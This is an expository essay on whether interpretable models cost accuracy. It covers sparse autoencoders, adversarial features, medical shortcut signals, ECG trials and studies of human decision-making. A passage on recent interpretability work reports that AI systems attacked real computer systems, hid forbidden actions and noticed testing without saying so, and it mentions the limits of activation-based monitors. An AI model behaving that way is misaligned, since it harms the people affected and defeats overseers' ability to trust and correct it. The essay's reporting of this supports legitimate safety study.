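The best-known measurement comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), an earlier OpenAI paper that Leo Gao also led. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. When the autoencoder's reconstruction *x̂* replaced the original activations *x*, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

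The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on another common measure, and a made-up example shows how both results can be true. A language model's loss is the average log perplexity per token, so lower is better. Suppose the full model has a loss of 2.0, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has a loss of 2.2, and setting the whole layer to zero raises the full model's loss to 12. An autoencoder that raises the loss to 2.2 then "recovers" (12 − 2.2)/(12 − 2.0) = 98% of the performance lost by zeroing the layer, but it also loses the benefit of 90% of the compute. The percentage is misleadingly high because zeroing a layer damages the model so much.

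The researcher Lucius Bushnaq complained that few people outside the field realised how large these losses were. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, estimated that replacing a single layer with one of the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Following a computation from start to finish requires replacing several layers. Gao basically agreed in a reply. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that the conversion into compute is hard to get right.

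Larger autoencoders have lower error, but Gao and colleagues found that the best fit to their data included an error that would remain however many features they added. They also found that larger language models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error, so the readable version has to grow with the model to stay equally faithful.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) reports newer measurements on models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Replacing the activity of a middle layer raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.24 in nine models, which makes perplexity 8% to 27% higher. These figures show that the gap still exists, but they can't show whether it has narrowed since 2024, because the autoencoders were small, with only four features for each number in *x*.

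Delisle and Tan also explained why autoencoders can look better than they are. Researchers often report how much of the variation in *x* the features account for. In the model Qwen-2.5-7B, about 99.9% of that variation lies along a single direction because of a few very large values that have little to do with what the text means. Their autoencoder could rebuild that direction almost perfectly, so it accounted for 99.96% of all the variation while missing 33% of the variation in the other directions. Handling the dominant direction separately reduced the damage to the model's predictions by up to 44%.

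They found that the features themselves can depend on chance. When they trained a second autoencoder on GPT-2 from a different random start, on average 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match in the second set. The original list was therefore mostly a product of chance in one training run, not a reliable account of how GPT-2 works. When they handled the dominant direction separately, at least 73% of the top 50 features matched in every affected model.

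### Whether ordinary neurons were readable all along

Some researchers now think the translation may be unnecessary. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied the neurons of the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for Goodfire, an interpretability company. For each piece of text, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. A small share of the neurons therefore accounts for most of the model's performance on any one text. On the invented scale above, though, that rise would still cancel the benefit of about half the compute.

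They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. To test a description, they removed the neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and substituted activations that another model had guessed from the description. For strong activations, the guesses repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. So a short description captures most of what a neuron does when strongly active but misses about a quarter, and a large model has many neurons.

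Their colleague Nick Cammarata makes a bolder argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He returns to InceptionV1, an early image network whose last layer had almost no readable neurons. Many researchers concluded that networks run out of room and pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Cammarata instead attributes the unreadable neurons to design flaws that engineers have since fixed for other reasons. With those fixes and the same size and training data, 99–100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. This held for versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes.

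If Cammarata is right, changes made to help deep networks learn also made them easier to interpret, which is the opposite of a trade-off. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on his judgement of what counts as one concept. His evidence also concerns what Lipton calls decomposability. A person may know what every neuron responds to and still be unable to predict what thousands of them will produce together.

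Readable neurons have done fairly well in practical tests, though how they compared with trained methods depended on the task. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons partly by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For changing a model's behaviour, adjusting neurons worked about as well as methods that need training.

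### The record of the most capable models

The most capable language models have improved enormously even though no one fully understands how they work. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, the best model scored 8% when Phan and colleagues introduced the test in January 2025. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, though that model could use tools, which may account for part of the rise. Anthropic also reported that, during testing, the new model took 30 hours to write the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check.

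Researchers who had set out to explain such models completely have changed their aims. Anthropic's interpretability team had long tried to break networks down into readable components and describe how these interact. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proven difficult, which fits the proofs that such an account of a very capable model must be long. But much of the reason for the change was urgency, because Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and researchers needed to find out why. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar turn away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

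One of the newer tools describes a model's activations in plain English, though incompletely. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two copies of a language model. The first turns a list of activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding them accurately. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions pointed to cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but had not said so in writing. As with other post hoc explanations, the descriptions may not be faithful, because training does not directly reward a true description over one that merely helps the second copy. According to Lindsey, tools that translate activity into text now support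 monitors that Anthropic runs in daily use, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

The scores on Humanity's Last Exam show that a model can reach them without being interpretable. Nobody knows what an interpretable model would have scored with the same money, data and engineering effort, because nobody has trained one on that scale. The closest estimate is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute. That figure comes from small models trained on Python code, and the ratio might be lower or higher for a large one. Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of interpretable models up to the capability of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

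## Signals that models use and people do not perceive

A network that learns its own features can pick up patterns that people do not notice. If those patterns help it answer correctly, limiting it to features people can see and name will make it less accurate.

Researchers came across such patterns through adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no real difference, yet the network changes its answer. For instance, a photograph still looks like a dog, but the network labels it a cat. Many researchers treated this as a malfunction. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the alteration changes a pattern that does help to tell dogs from cats.

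### Learning from labels that look wrong

Their argument depends on what happens to a useful feature when someone tampers with the image. Let *y* be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let *f*(*x*) measure how strongly a feature is present in image *x*, on a scale with an average of zero. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the right answer:

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0

Here E is the average over all images. The feature is robustly useful if this remains true after an adversary makes the most damaging small change δ to each image:

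E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0

The shape of an animal's muzzle would probably pass both tests. A faint texture might pass only the first, which would make it a useful but non-robust feature.

To find out how much non-robust features matter, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else was useful:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.
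2. They took a training photograph, such as a dog, and picked a class at random, such as cat.
3. They altered the pixels very slightly so that the network classified the photograph as a cat. People still saw a dog.
4. They stored the altered photograph with the label "cat".
5. After doing this for the whole training set, they trained a new network on the result and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

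The new labels look random to a person. Someone learning the classes from what they could see would do no better than guessing, which is right 10% of the time, whereas the new network was right 63.3% of the time.

A second version of the experiment addressed the possibility that the altered photographs contained a slight visible trace of a cat. Every class had its own fixed wrong label, so all dogs might be labelled as cats. A network that relied on what is visible in these photographs would call real dogs cats, but accuracy was still far above chance. The experiment also worked on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a few broad groups such as dogs, birds and fish.

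| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones.

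Ilyas and colleagues argued that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful. A heat map that highlights a dog's ears would look sensible but leave out part of the reason for the network's answer. Developers who want a better explanation would have to change the training so that the network uses the features people use.

### The accuracy lost by ignoring faint patterns

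Adversarial training makes a network less likely to learn features that a small change to an image can reverse. At each step, a program finds the small change to each image that most increases the network's error, and the network trains on the altered image with its correct label.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured the effect on unaltered images. When the program could change each colour value by up to 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.2% to 89.6%. With up to 8 steps, it fell to 79.6%, while accuracy on images altered by up to 8 steps rose from zero to 41.9%.

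The robust networks were also somewhat easier to relate to what people see. Tsipras and colleagues mapped how sensitive each network's error was to each pixel. The maps looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed edges and outlines for robust ones. The robust networks were still black boxes, because the maps show which pixels matter but not how the network combines them.

They explained the loss of accuracy with an artificial example. One strong feature is right 95% of the time. There are also 10,000 weak features, each of which leans towards the right answer by only 0.03, with a standard deviation of 1. Their average also leans by 0.03, but its standard deviation is only 0.01, so it is right 99.9% of the time. An adversary who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong answer makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time.

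Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this problem on such data. If a classifier's error on ordinary examples is δ, its accuracy under attack is at most 19δ. A classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary examples is therefore right at most 19% of the time under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time in both conditions, and it is the only one a person could apply without a computer.

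Adversarial training raised accuracy only when the training set was small, particularly on a collection of handwritten digits. As the training set grew, the gain became a loss, as learning theory predicts for a fixed restriction.

The proof concerns invented data, and the trade-off might be avoidable for real photographs. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic" and results from current training methods. Photographs of different classes in the usual benchmarks are far enough apart that a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust.

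Those methods have improved without closing the gap. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary networks of the same or similar design. On average, the robust networks were 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the benchmark. The gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Only two robust networks beat their counterparts, each by less than half a point. About half of the comparisons used an approximate match. When only exact matches were counted, the range was 4 to 14 points.

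These figures are only a rough guide to how much requiring interpretability would reduce performance on images. Adversarial training removes features that are easy to tamper with, which overlap only partly with those that people can't perceive. It also leaves the network far too complex for people to follow, so a real interpretability constraint could reduce performance more.

### What the faint patterns are

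Later researchers have disputed how much the faint patterns have to do with the objects in the pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built CIFAR-10 training sets containing only robust or only non-robust features, then tried other training methods on them, including one in which a network learns without labels by filling in hidden patches of an image. They compared each method's accuracy with what it achieved on ordinary photographs. The worst result among four methods was 79% of the ordinary accuracy with robust features and 31% with non-robust features. They concluded that non-robust features are more like shortcuts that happen to suit one training method than like real properties of cats and dogs.

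Other adversarial examples don't seem to involve features of the data. Crawford and colleagues checked whether an alteration that fooled one network also affected copies trained from different random starts. When changes were limited to 1 step in 255, about 64% of the successful alterations had hardly any effect on the copies, so they exploited a quirk of one network. When the limit was 8 steps, almost none were of this kind. The researchers also made alterations designed to fool only one network and trained new networks on the altered images. These networks were about 8% to 11% accurate on ordinary photographs, no better than guessing. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such cases and claimed only that non-robust features are one cause of the vulnerability.

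Another explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has room to keep separate, so they overlap. A small change to the input can then disturb many of them at once. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that overlap and robustness each affected the other in very small networks. In a full-sized image network, they tested only whether changing robustness changed the overlap, and found that it did. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause.

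These patterns can slightly influence people's choices. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two nearly identical versions of a photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed something else entirely. In three experiments with nearly 400 participants each, people chose the version that networks also rated more cat-like about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance. An earlier study, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used different images and tasks and found that agreement between people and networks on adversarial images dropped nearly to chance under careful controls. At most, people have a weak sensitivity that appears when nothing else guides their choice, and it would not help them check a model's answer.

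### Medical signals that specialists had missed

A person could see by other means anything that a network learns from a photograph of a cat. In medicine, though, a pattern that nobody had noticed might reveal something new about the patient.

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on photographs of the retina (the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye) from 284,335 patients. They tested the networks on 12,026 other patients from a British research project and 999 from an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. The networks distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97 in both groups, although eye specialists can't readily do this from a photograph. They also estimated age to within about 3.3 years on average in the British group.

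The network was less impressive at predicting heart disease. Its AUC for heart attacks and similar events within five years was 0.70, compared with 0.72 for a standard European risk calculator. Age alone gave an AUC of 0.66, and the network could estimate age from the photograph, so much of its ability to predict heart disease may have come from estimating age. All these figures are uncertain because only 150 such events occurred in the test group.

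Poplin and colleagues used heat maps to look for the source of each signal. Eye specialists who didn't know what the model was predicting examined 100 photographs, and the maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The maps came from separate, smaller and less accurate models, so they are weak evidence about the networks that scored 0.97.

Three years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had yet replicated the result on sex. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reached an AUC of 0.93 with a tool that requires no programming, using photographs from 84,743 people in the same British project. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information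 in the wild on fundus photography*, reached an AUC of only 0.80 with 135,667 photographs from a mixed group of clinic patients. The signal therefore seems to be real, but its strength depends on whose eyes are photographed.

People have since identified part of this signal. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that women's retinas appear slightly greener and bluer than men's in photographs, the optic disc is more oval, and one of the arteries runs closer to the centre of vision. A simple statistical model using measurements like these reached an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults. The network reached 0.97, but it used more than a million photographs and the simple model only 111, so the gap doesn't show how much interpretability limits accuracy. Nobody knows how well the simple model would do with as much data.

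In 2022, Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists can't do. The networks achieved an AUC of 0.91 or higher. Differences in body mass index and disease did not explain the result. The networks still succeeded after the researchers filtered the images so heavily that experts could no longer tell they were X-rays. A network trained to diagnose disease might use the same signal and treat groups of patients differently, and nobody would notice by looking at the X-rays.

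Doctors have read the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, by eye for generations. Neural networks can find things in it that doctors usually need other tests to discover. One is a low ejection fraction, which means the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. Doctors normally measure ejection fraction with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology*, a 2025 review, gives an AUC above 0.90 for detecting a low ejection fraction from the ECG alone.

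Networks can also estimate the risk of death from an ECG. *Prognostic Significance of AI-Enhanced ECG for Emergency Department Patients* covers 11,508 visits to one emergency department during which patients had two ECGs before going home. A model predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.79 from the first ECG and 0.83 from the second.

Apparent mistakes by such models can also be informative. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram model for predicting heart failure with preserved ejection fraction* tested a network for detecting a form of heart failure that is hard to diagnose. Among patients without the diagnosis, 0.5% of those the network flagged died of heart disease or entered hospital with heart failure over a median of four years, compared with 0.2% of those it cleared. The network may have detected early disease, or it may merely have flagged older people.

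### When the signal comes from the hospital

A pattern that people don't perceive can also be a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the answer in the training data for a reason that won't hold when the model is used. John Zech and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 with about 158,000 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a network on images from two of the systems to detect pneumonia. It had an AUC of 0.93 on new patients from those two systems, but only 0.82 on patients from the third.

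Pneumonia was far more common in one of the two hospital systems that supplied the training X-rays than in the other. The researchers found that a network could identify which system an X-ray came from almost perfectly, using clues such as the metal markers that technicians place in the frame. A network that identifies the hospital can raise or lower its estimate of pneumonia without using any information from the lungs.

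A model can score well above chance by detecting only which hospital an X-ray came from. Suppose, for example, that two hospitals each supply half of the X-rays, and 30% of patients have pneumonia at the first and 2% at the second. A model that reads only the hospital's marker on each X-ray, and assigns a higher risk to everyone from the first hospital, has an AUC of 0.76. Its AUC is again 0.76 when tested on thousands of new patients from the same two hospitals. At a third hospital, where every X-ray carries the same marker, its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

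Test accuracy can't reveal the difference because the test set normally comes from the same source as the training set, so the marker is predictive in both. Holding back more patients for testing only makes the misleading figure more precise.

Whether a signal is a shortcut also depends on the model's purpose. The retinal signal for sex is at least partly real anatomy. But if a certain eye disease were more common in men than in women in one clinic's records, a network trained on those records could use sex to predict the disease, and its predictions would be less accurate wherever the difference was smaller.

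### Checks that can expose a shortcut

The most obvious check is to test a model on data from new sites. Poplin and colleagues tested their networks on two very different groups of patients, but both groups came from organisations that had also supplied training photographs. Korot and colleagues used 252 photographs from a London eye hospital that had supplied no training photographs, and accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%.

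The likeliest explanation for that drop is that disease had obscured a genuine signal, not that the model had relied on a shortcut. Many of the hospital's patients had disease in the fovea, the centre of the retina. Accuracy was 69.4% in the affected eyes and 85.4%, almost the same as before, in eyes with a healthy fovea. Steady accuracy at a new hospital doesn't rule out a shortcut either. A model that rates pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk would remain accurate at any hospital that gives such patients extra care.

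Researchers can also edit the input, for example by covering the metal marker in an X-ray or pasting in a marker from another hospital, and see whether the prediction changes. A change is stronger evidence than a heat map that the marker affected the prediction, but someone has to suspect the marker first. Gichoya and colleagues filtered their X-rays and ruled out several explanations for the race signal, but could not find one that accounted for it. An edited image may also look so unlike the training data that the network responds to the editing itself.

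A randomised trial can test a model without anyone having to identify the signal it uses. Researchers randomly assign patients to care with or without the model, then compare their outcomes. If the model relies on something that harms patients overall, the harm should appear in the results. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* notes that high diagnostic accuracy does not by itself lead to better outcomes. Its systematic search found only 11 prospective trials of ECG models.

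### Trials of models that read electrocardiograms

The strongest result so far comes from a trial of 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan. A network used each patient's ECG to estimate their risk of death, and in the intervention group it warned the doctor when the risk was high. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, 3.6% of patients in the intervention group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The benefit was mostly among patients whom the network had rated as high risk, whose death rate was 31% lower with the warnings (95% confidence interval 10% to 47%). This was the only randomised trial in the review whose main result was a mortality benefit.

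The doctors did not need to know what in the ECG had triggered the warning. Presumably the warning prompted them to look at the patient again, and they could then find the problem by ordinary means. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a 2025 review, notes that several of the trial's authors declared a financial interest in the system, which is a reason for other researchers to repeat the trial.

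Another trial in the same review, with 43,234 patients, tested alerts for a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. For patients in the emergency department, the median time from arrival to opening the blocked artery was 82 minutes with the alerts and 96 without. Doctors can recognise this kind of heart attack on an ECG themselves, so the gain probably came more from speed than from detecting a signal they can't see.

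Trials of models for low ejection fraction have mostly measured diagnoses. *Deep learning for electrocardiogram interpretation* describes an American trial by Yao and colleagues with 22,641 patients and 120 care teams, in which teams that received alerts diagnosed significantly more patients with weak hearts. In a Nigerian trial with about 1,200 women who were pregnant or had recently given birth, screening with an ECG model and a digital stethoscope found weak hearts in 4.1%, against 2.0% with usual care. Earlier diagnosis should help patients if treatment follows, but neither result shows that patients benefited.

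*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a 2025 trial among hospital inpatients in which 4.3% of patients in the alert group died within 30 days, compared with 4.5% in the control group, a difference well within chance. About 17% of each group had an echocardiogram, so the alerts did not increase the number of these tests either. Both were secondary outcomes, and 30 days is a short time for heart failure treatment to show an effect. Still, even an accurate alert may have little chance to help if doctors order no more tests than they would have without it.

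### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued that medicine should judge models much as it judges drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. But treatments based on plausible theories have harmed patients. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this would prevent a recurrence, until trials proved them wrong. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because people who took the supplements developed more lung cancer than those who didn't.

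London concluded that where people understand causes poorly, as they often do in medicine, good evidence that something works matters more than an explanation of why it should. Doctors can't fully explain many of their own judgements either. If a hospital chooses a simpler model that misses more disease, that choice harms patients, so London wanted evidence of a benefit that makes up for the harm.

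London also thought that readable models could lead people to mistake an association for a cause, as they would if they used the pneumonia model's asthma score to decide who needed care. He recommended approving each model for a specific task, testing it on data from varied settings, comparing it with standard care in a trial, and continuing to check it afterwards.

The main reply is that a trial covers only the patients, equipment, staff habits and model version involved in it. A drug contains the same molecule in every hospital, but a model's input changes when a hospital buys a new scanner or records its data differently. Developers also update their models, sometimes faster than anyone can complete a trial. A trial's main result is also an average, which can hide harm to a small group such as patients with asthma.

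Understanding a result helps people judge whether it will apply elsewhere. Once Korot and colleagues knew that disease in the fovea made their model less accurate, they could say which patients it would probably fail on, without a new study at every clinic. Drug researchers similarly use knowledge of the body to judge whether a result in adults will hold in children.

This reply doesn't remove the need for trials of interpretable models, because people can read a scorecard correctly and still be wrong about whether using it helps patients. But interpretable models do have an advantage after the trial. When a hospital changes its equipment, staff can check whether any of a scorecard's features depend on the old machine, whereas they would have to test a black-box model again.

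## Experiments with people who use a model's output

When a person makes the final decision, as the doctors did in the electrocardiogram trials, an interpretable model might lead to better decisions even if its test error is slightly higher.

### A proof about combining two sources of information

Varshney, Khanduri and colleagues (2018), in *Why Interpretability in Machine Learning?*, offered a mathematical argument for this. They used distributed detection theory, which studies how separate sensors should pool what they observe, and treated the model as one sensor and the person as another:

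1. The model takes in its features and calculates how much more probable they are if the right answer is yes than if it is no. This number is the likelihood ratio.
2. The model passes on a coarse version of the ratio, as one of *k* levels.
3. The person combines that level with an observation of their own and decides.

In this scheme, a black-box model has two levels (*k* = 2) because it answers only yes or no, and an interpretable model has three or more. The proof shows that the joint decision improves as *k* grows.

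Suppose, for example, that half of a doctor's patients have a disease. The doctor's own examination is right 70% of the time, and a model's verdict is right 75% of the time. If the doctor sees only the verdict, the doctor does best by always following it, so the examination adds nothing and joint accuracy is 75%. Now suppose the model also marks each verdict as strong or weak. Out of 100 patients, 45 get a strong verdict, which is right for 40 of them, and 55 get a weak one, which is right for 35. Weak verdicts are right only 64% of the time, less often than the examination, so the doctor should follow the strong verdicts and otherwise rely on the examination. Joint accuracy then rises to 78.5%.

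The proof measures how well the model's message separates the two answers by a quantity called Chernoff information:

C = −log [ min over λ of Σ p_j^(1−λ) · q_j^λ ]

Here p_j and q_j are the probabilities that the model sends level *j* when the right answer is yes and when it is no, the sum runs over all levels, and λ lies between 0 and 1. Splitting a level into two that carry different evidence always raises C, from 0.14 to 0.21 in the example. A higher C means the error of the best decision rule shrinks faster as evidence accumulates. For a single decision, a person who receives the finer message can ignore the extra detail, so the best use of it can't be worse than the best use of a bare verdict.

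The result depends on assumptions that matter in practice. Given the right answer, the person's information must be independent of the model's, which is unlikely when a radiologist and a network look at the same scan. Varshney and colleagues conjecture that the conclusion would hold without this assumption. They also assume unlimited data, which makes black-box and interpretable models equally accurate, so the proof leaves out the disputed loss of accuracy. The person must combine the two sources perfectly. In the example, a doctor who always trusted the examination would be right 70% of the time, which is worse than the model alone. The number of levels must also stay small, because people can take in only a limited amount of information.

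The scheme also defines "interpretable" loosely, as having an output with more than two levels. A black box that reports a 92% chance of disease meets that definition, and Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't distinguish it from a model that a person can follow. So the proof is a good reason to have models report how sure they are, but it doesn't show that people decide better when they can see how a model works, which has to be tested in experiments.

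### Showing people how a simple model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four randomised experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model. For some, the model used two features (bathrooms and floor area), and for others it used eight. Some could see the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each and the same predictions. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model, and the interpretable version was just as accurate.

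For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at guessing its predictions. People who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind even those who saw no weights. A linear model with eight weights is interpretable by most definitions, but it was apparently too complex for people to use as they went along.

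Being able to predict the model did not change how closely people followed it. On ordinary apartments, those who saw the clear two-feature model strayed from its predictions about as much as those who saw the eight-feature black box. People with a model were more accurate than people without one, but they would have been more accurate still if they had adopted its predictions.

The last two apartments were unusual, with a single bedroom but two or three bathrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the $350,000 weight corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment less than people who saw only the prediction, even though the weight could have helped them spot the problem. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

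The other two experiments suggest why. When participants estimated every price themselves before seeing the model, those who could see its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. The weights had probably drawn people's attention away from the apartment, which is a problem with how people were using the model.

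The participants were members of the public who each judged a dozen apartments, so the results may not carry over to specialists. The setting also differed from the pneumonia project, where researchers studied the model before anyone used it on patients and had time to ask why asthma appeared to be protective. People who have to judge one case after another have less time to think about the weights. Studying a model beforehand could still help researchers catch errors, even if nobody catches them during use.

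In a field experiment at Tapestry, the company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, employees also did not benefit from an interpretable model. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied the staff who decide how many of each product to send to each store. For half of the decisions, staff received advice from an interpretable model, a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the other half, they received advice from a black-box machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays. The two models performed about equally well. When staff felt very uncertain, they accepted more of the black-box model's advice and made better decisions with it. Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*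 that overruling the interpretable model led to more empty shelves and lower revenue.

In interviews, the researchers found what they call overconfident troubleshooting. Staff made up reasons why the simple model had gone wrong in a particular case, then rejected sound advice. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of readability, because staff also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the black box, and some of their trust in it came from trusting those colleagues.

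### Explaining a black box to clinicians

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued that post hoc explanations offer doctors little. Because these explanations only approximate the black box, doctors who rely on them get what the paper calls "ersatz understanding", the feeling that they understand the model better when they don't. An explanation may change completely when a few pixels change, and a reassuring one can make a doctor overconfident. Babic and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to rely on clinical trials, and to let users vary a patient's details and see how the output changes.

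*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a model's bad advice. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw some predictions from a standard model and some from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations. Without any model, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

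| Advice | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Explanations recovered about 2.3 points of the accuracy clinicians lost when using the biased model, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they might have had no effect or might have undone more than half of the loss. Even in the better case, clinicians would have been more accurate without the model.

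Explanations add less when the model is already accurate. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The 0.8-point gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

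Other experiments had better results. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the model also highlighted parts of the image than with the black box alone. They were also more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, which Jabbour's clinicians had not done reliably. A scoping review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found that clinicians' trust matched how good the system was in 11 of 57 studies. But in three of those 11, people sometimes relied on the system too much, particularly when they found an explanation very reassuring or were short of time.

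An explanation can also contain a lot of information about the task without fully describing the model. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds predictors from explanations and tests their accuracy. The black box had an AUC of 0.917, an interpretable GAM had 0.900, and a predictor built from the explanations had 0.895. So the explanations contained almost as much useful information as the GAM did. This weakens the claim that post hoc explanations are of little use. However, these explanations were read by a program, and a doctor might learn much less from them.

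### Explanations written by language models

Large language models can explain a diagnosis in ordinary prose. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

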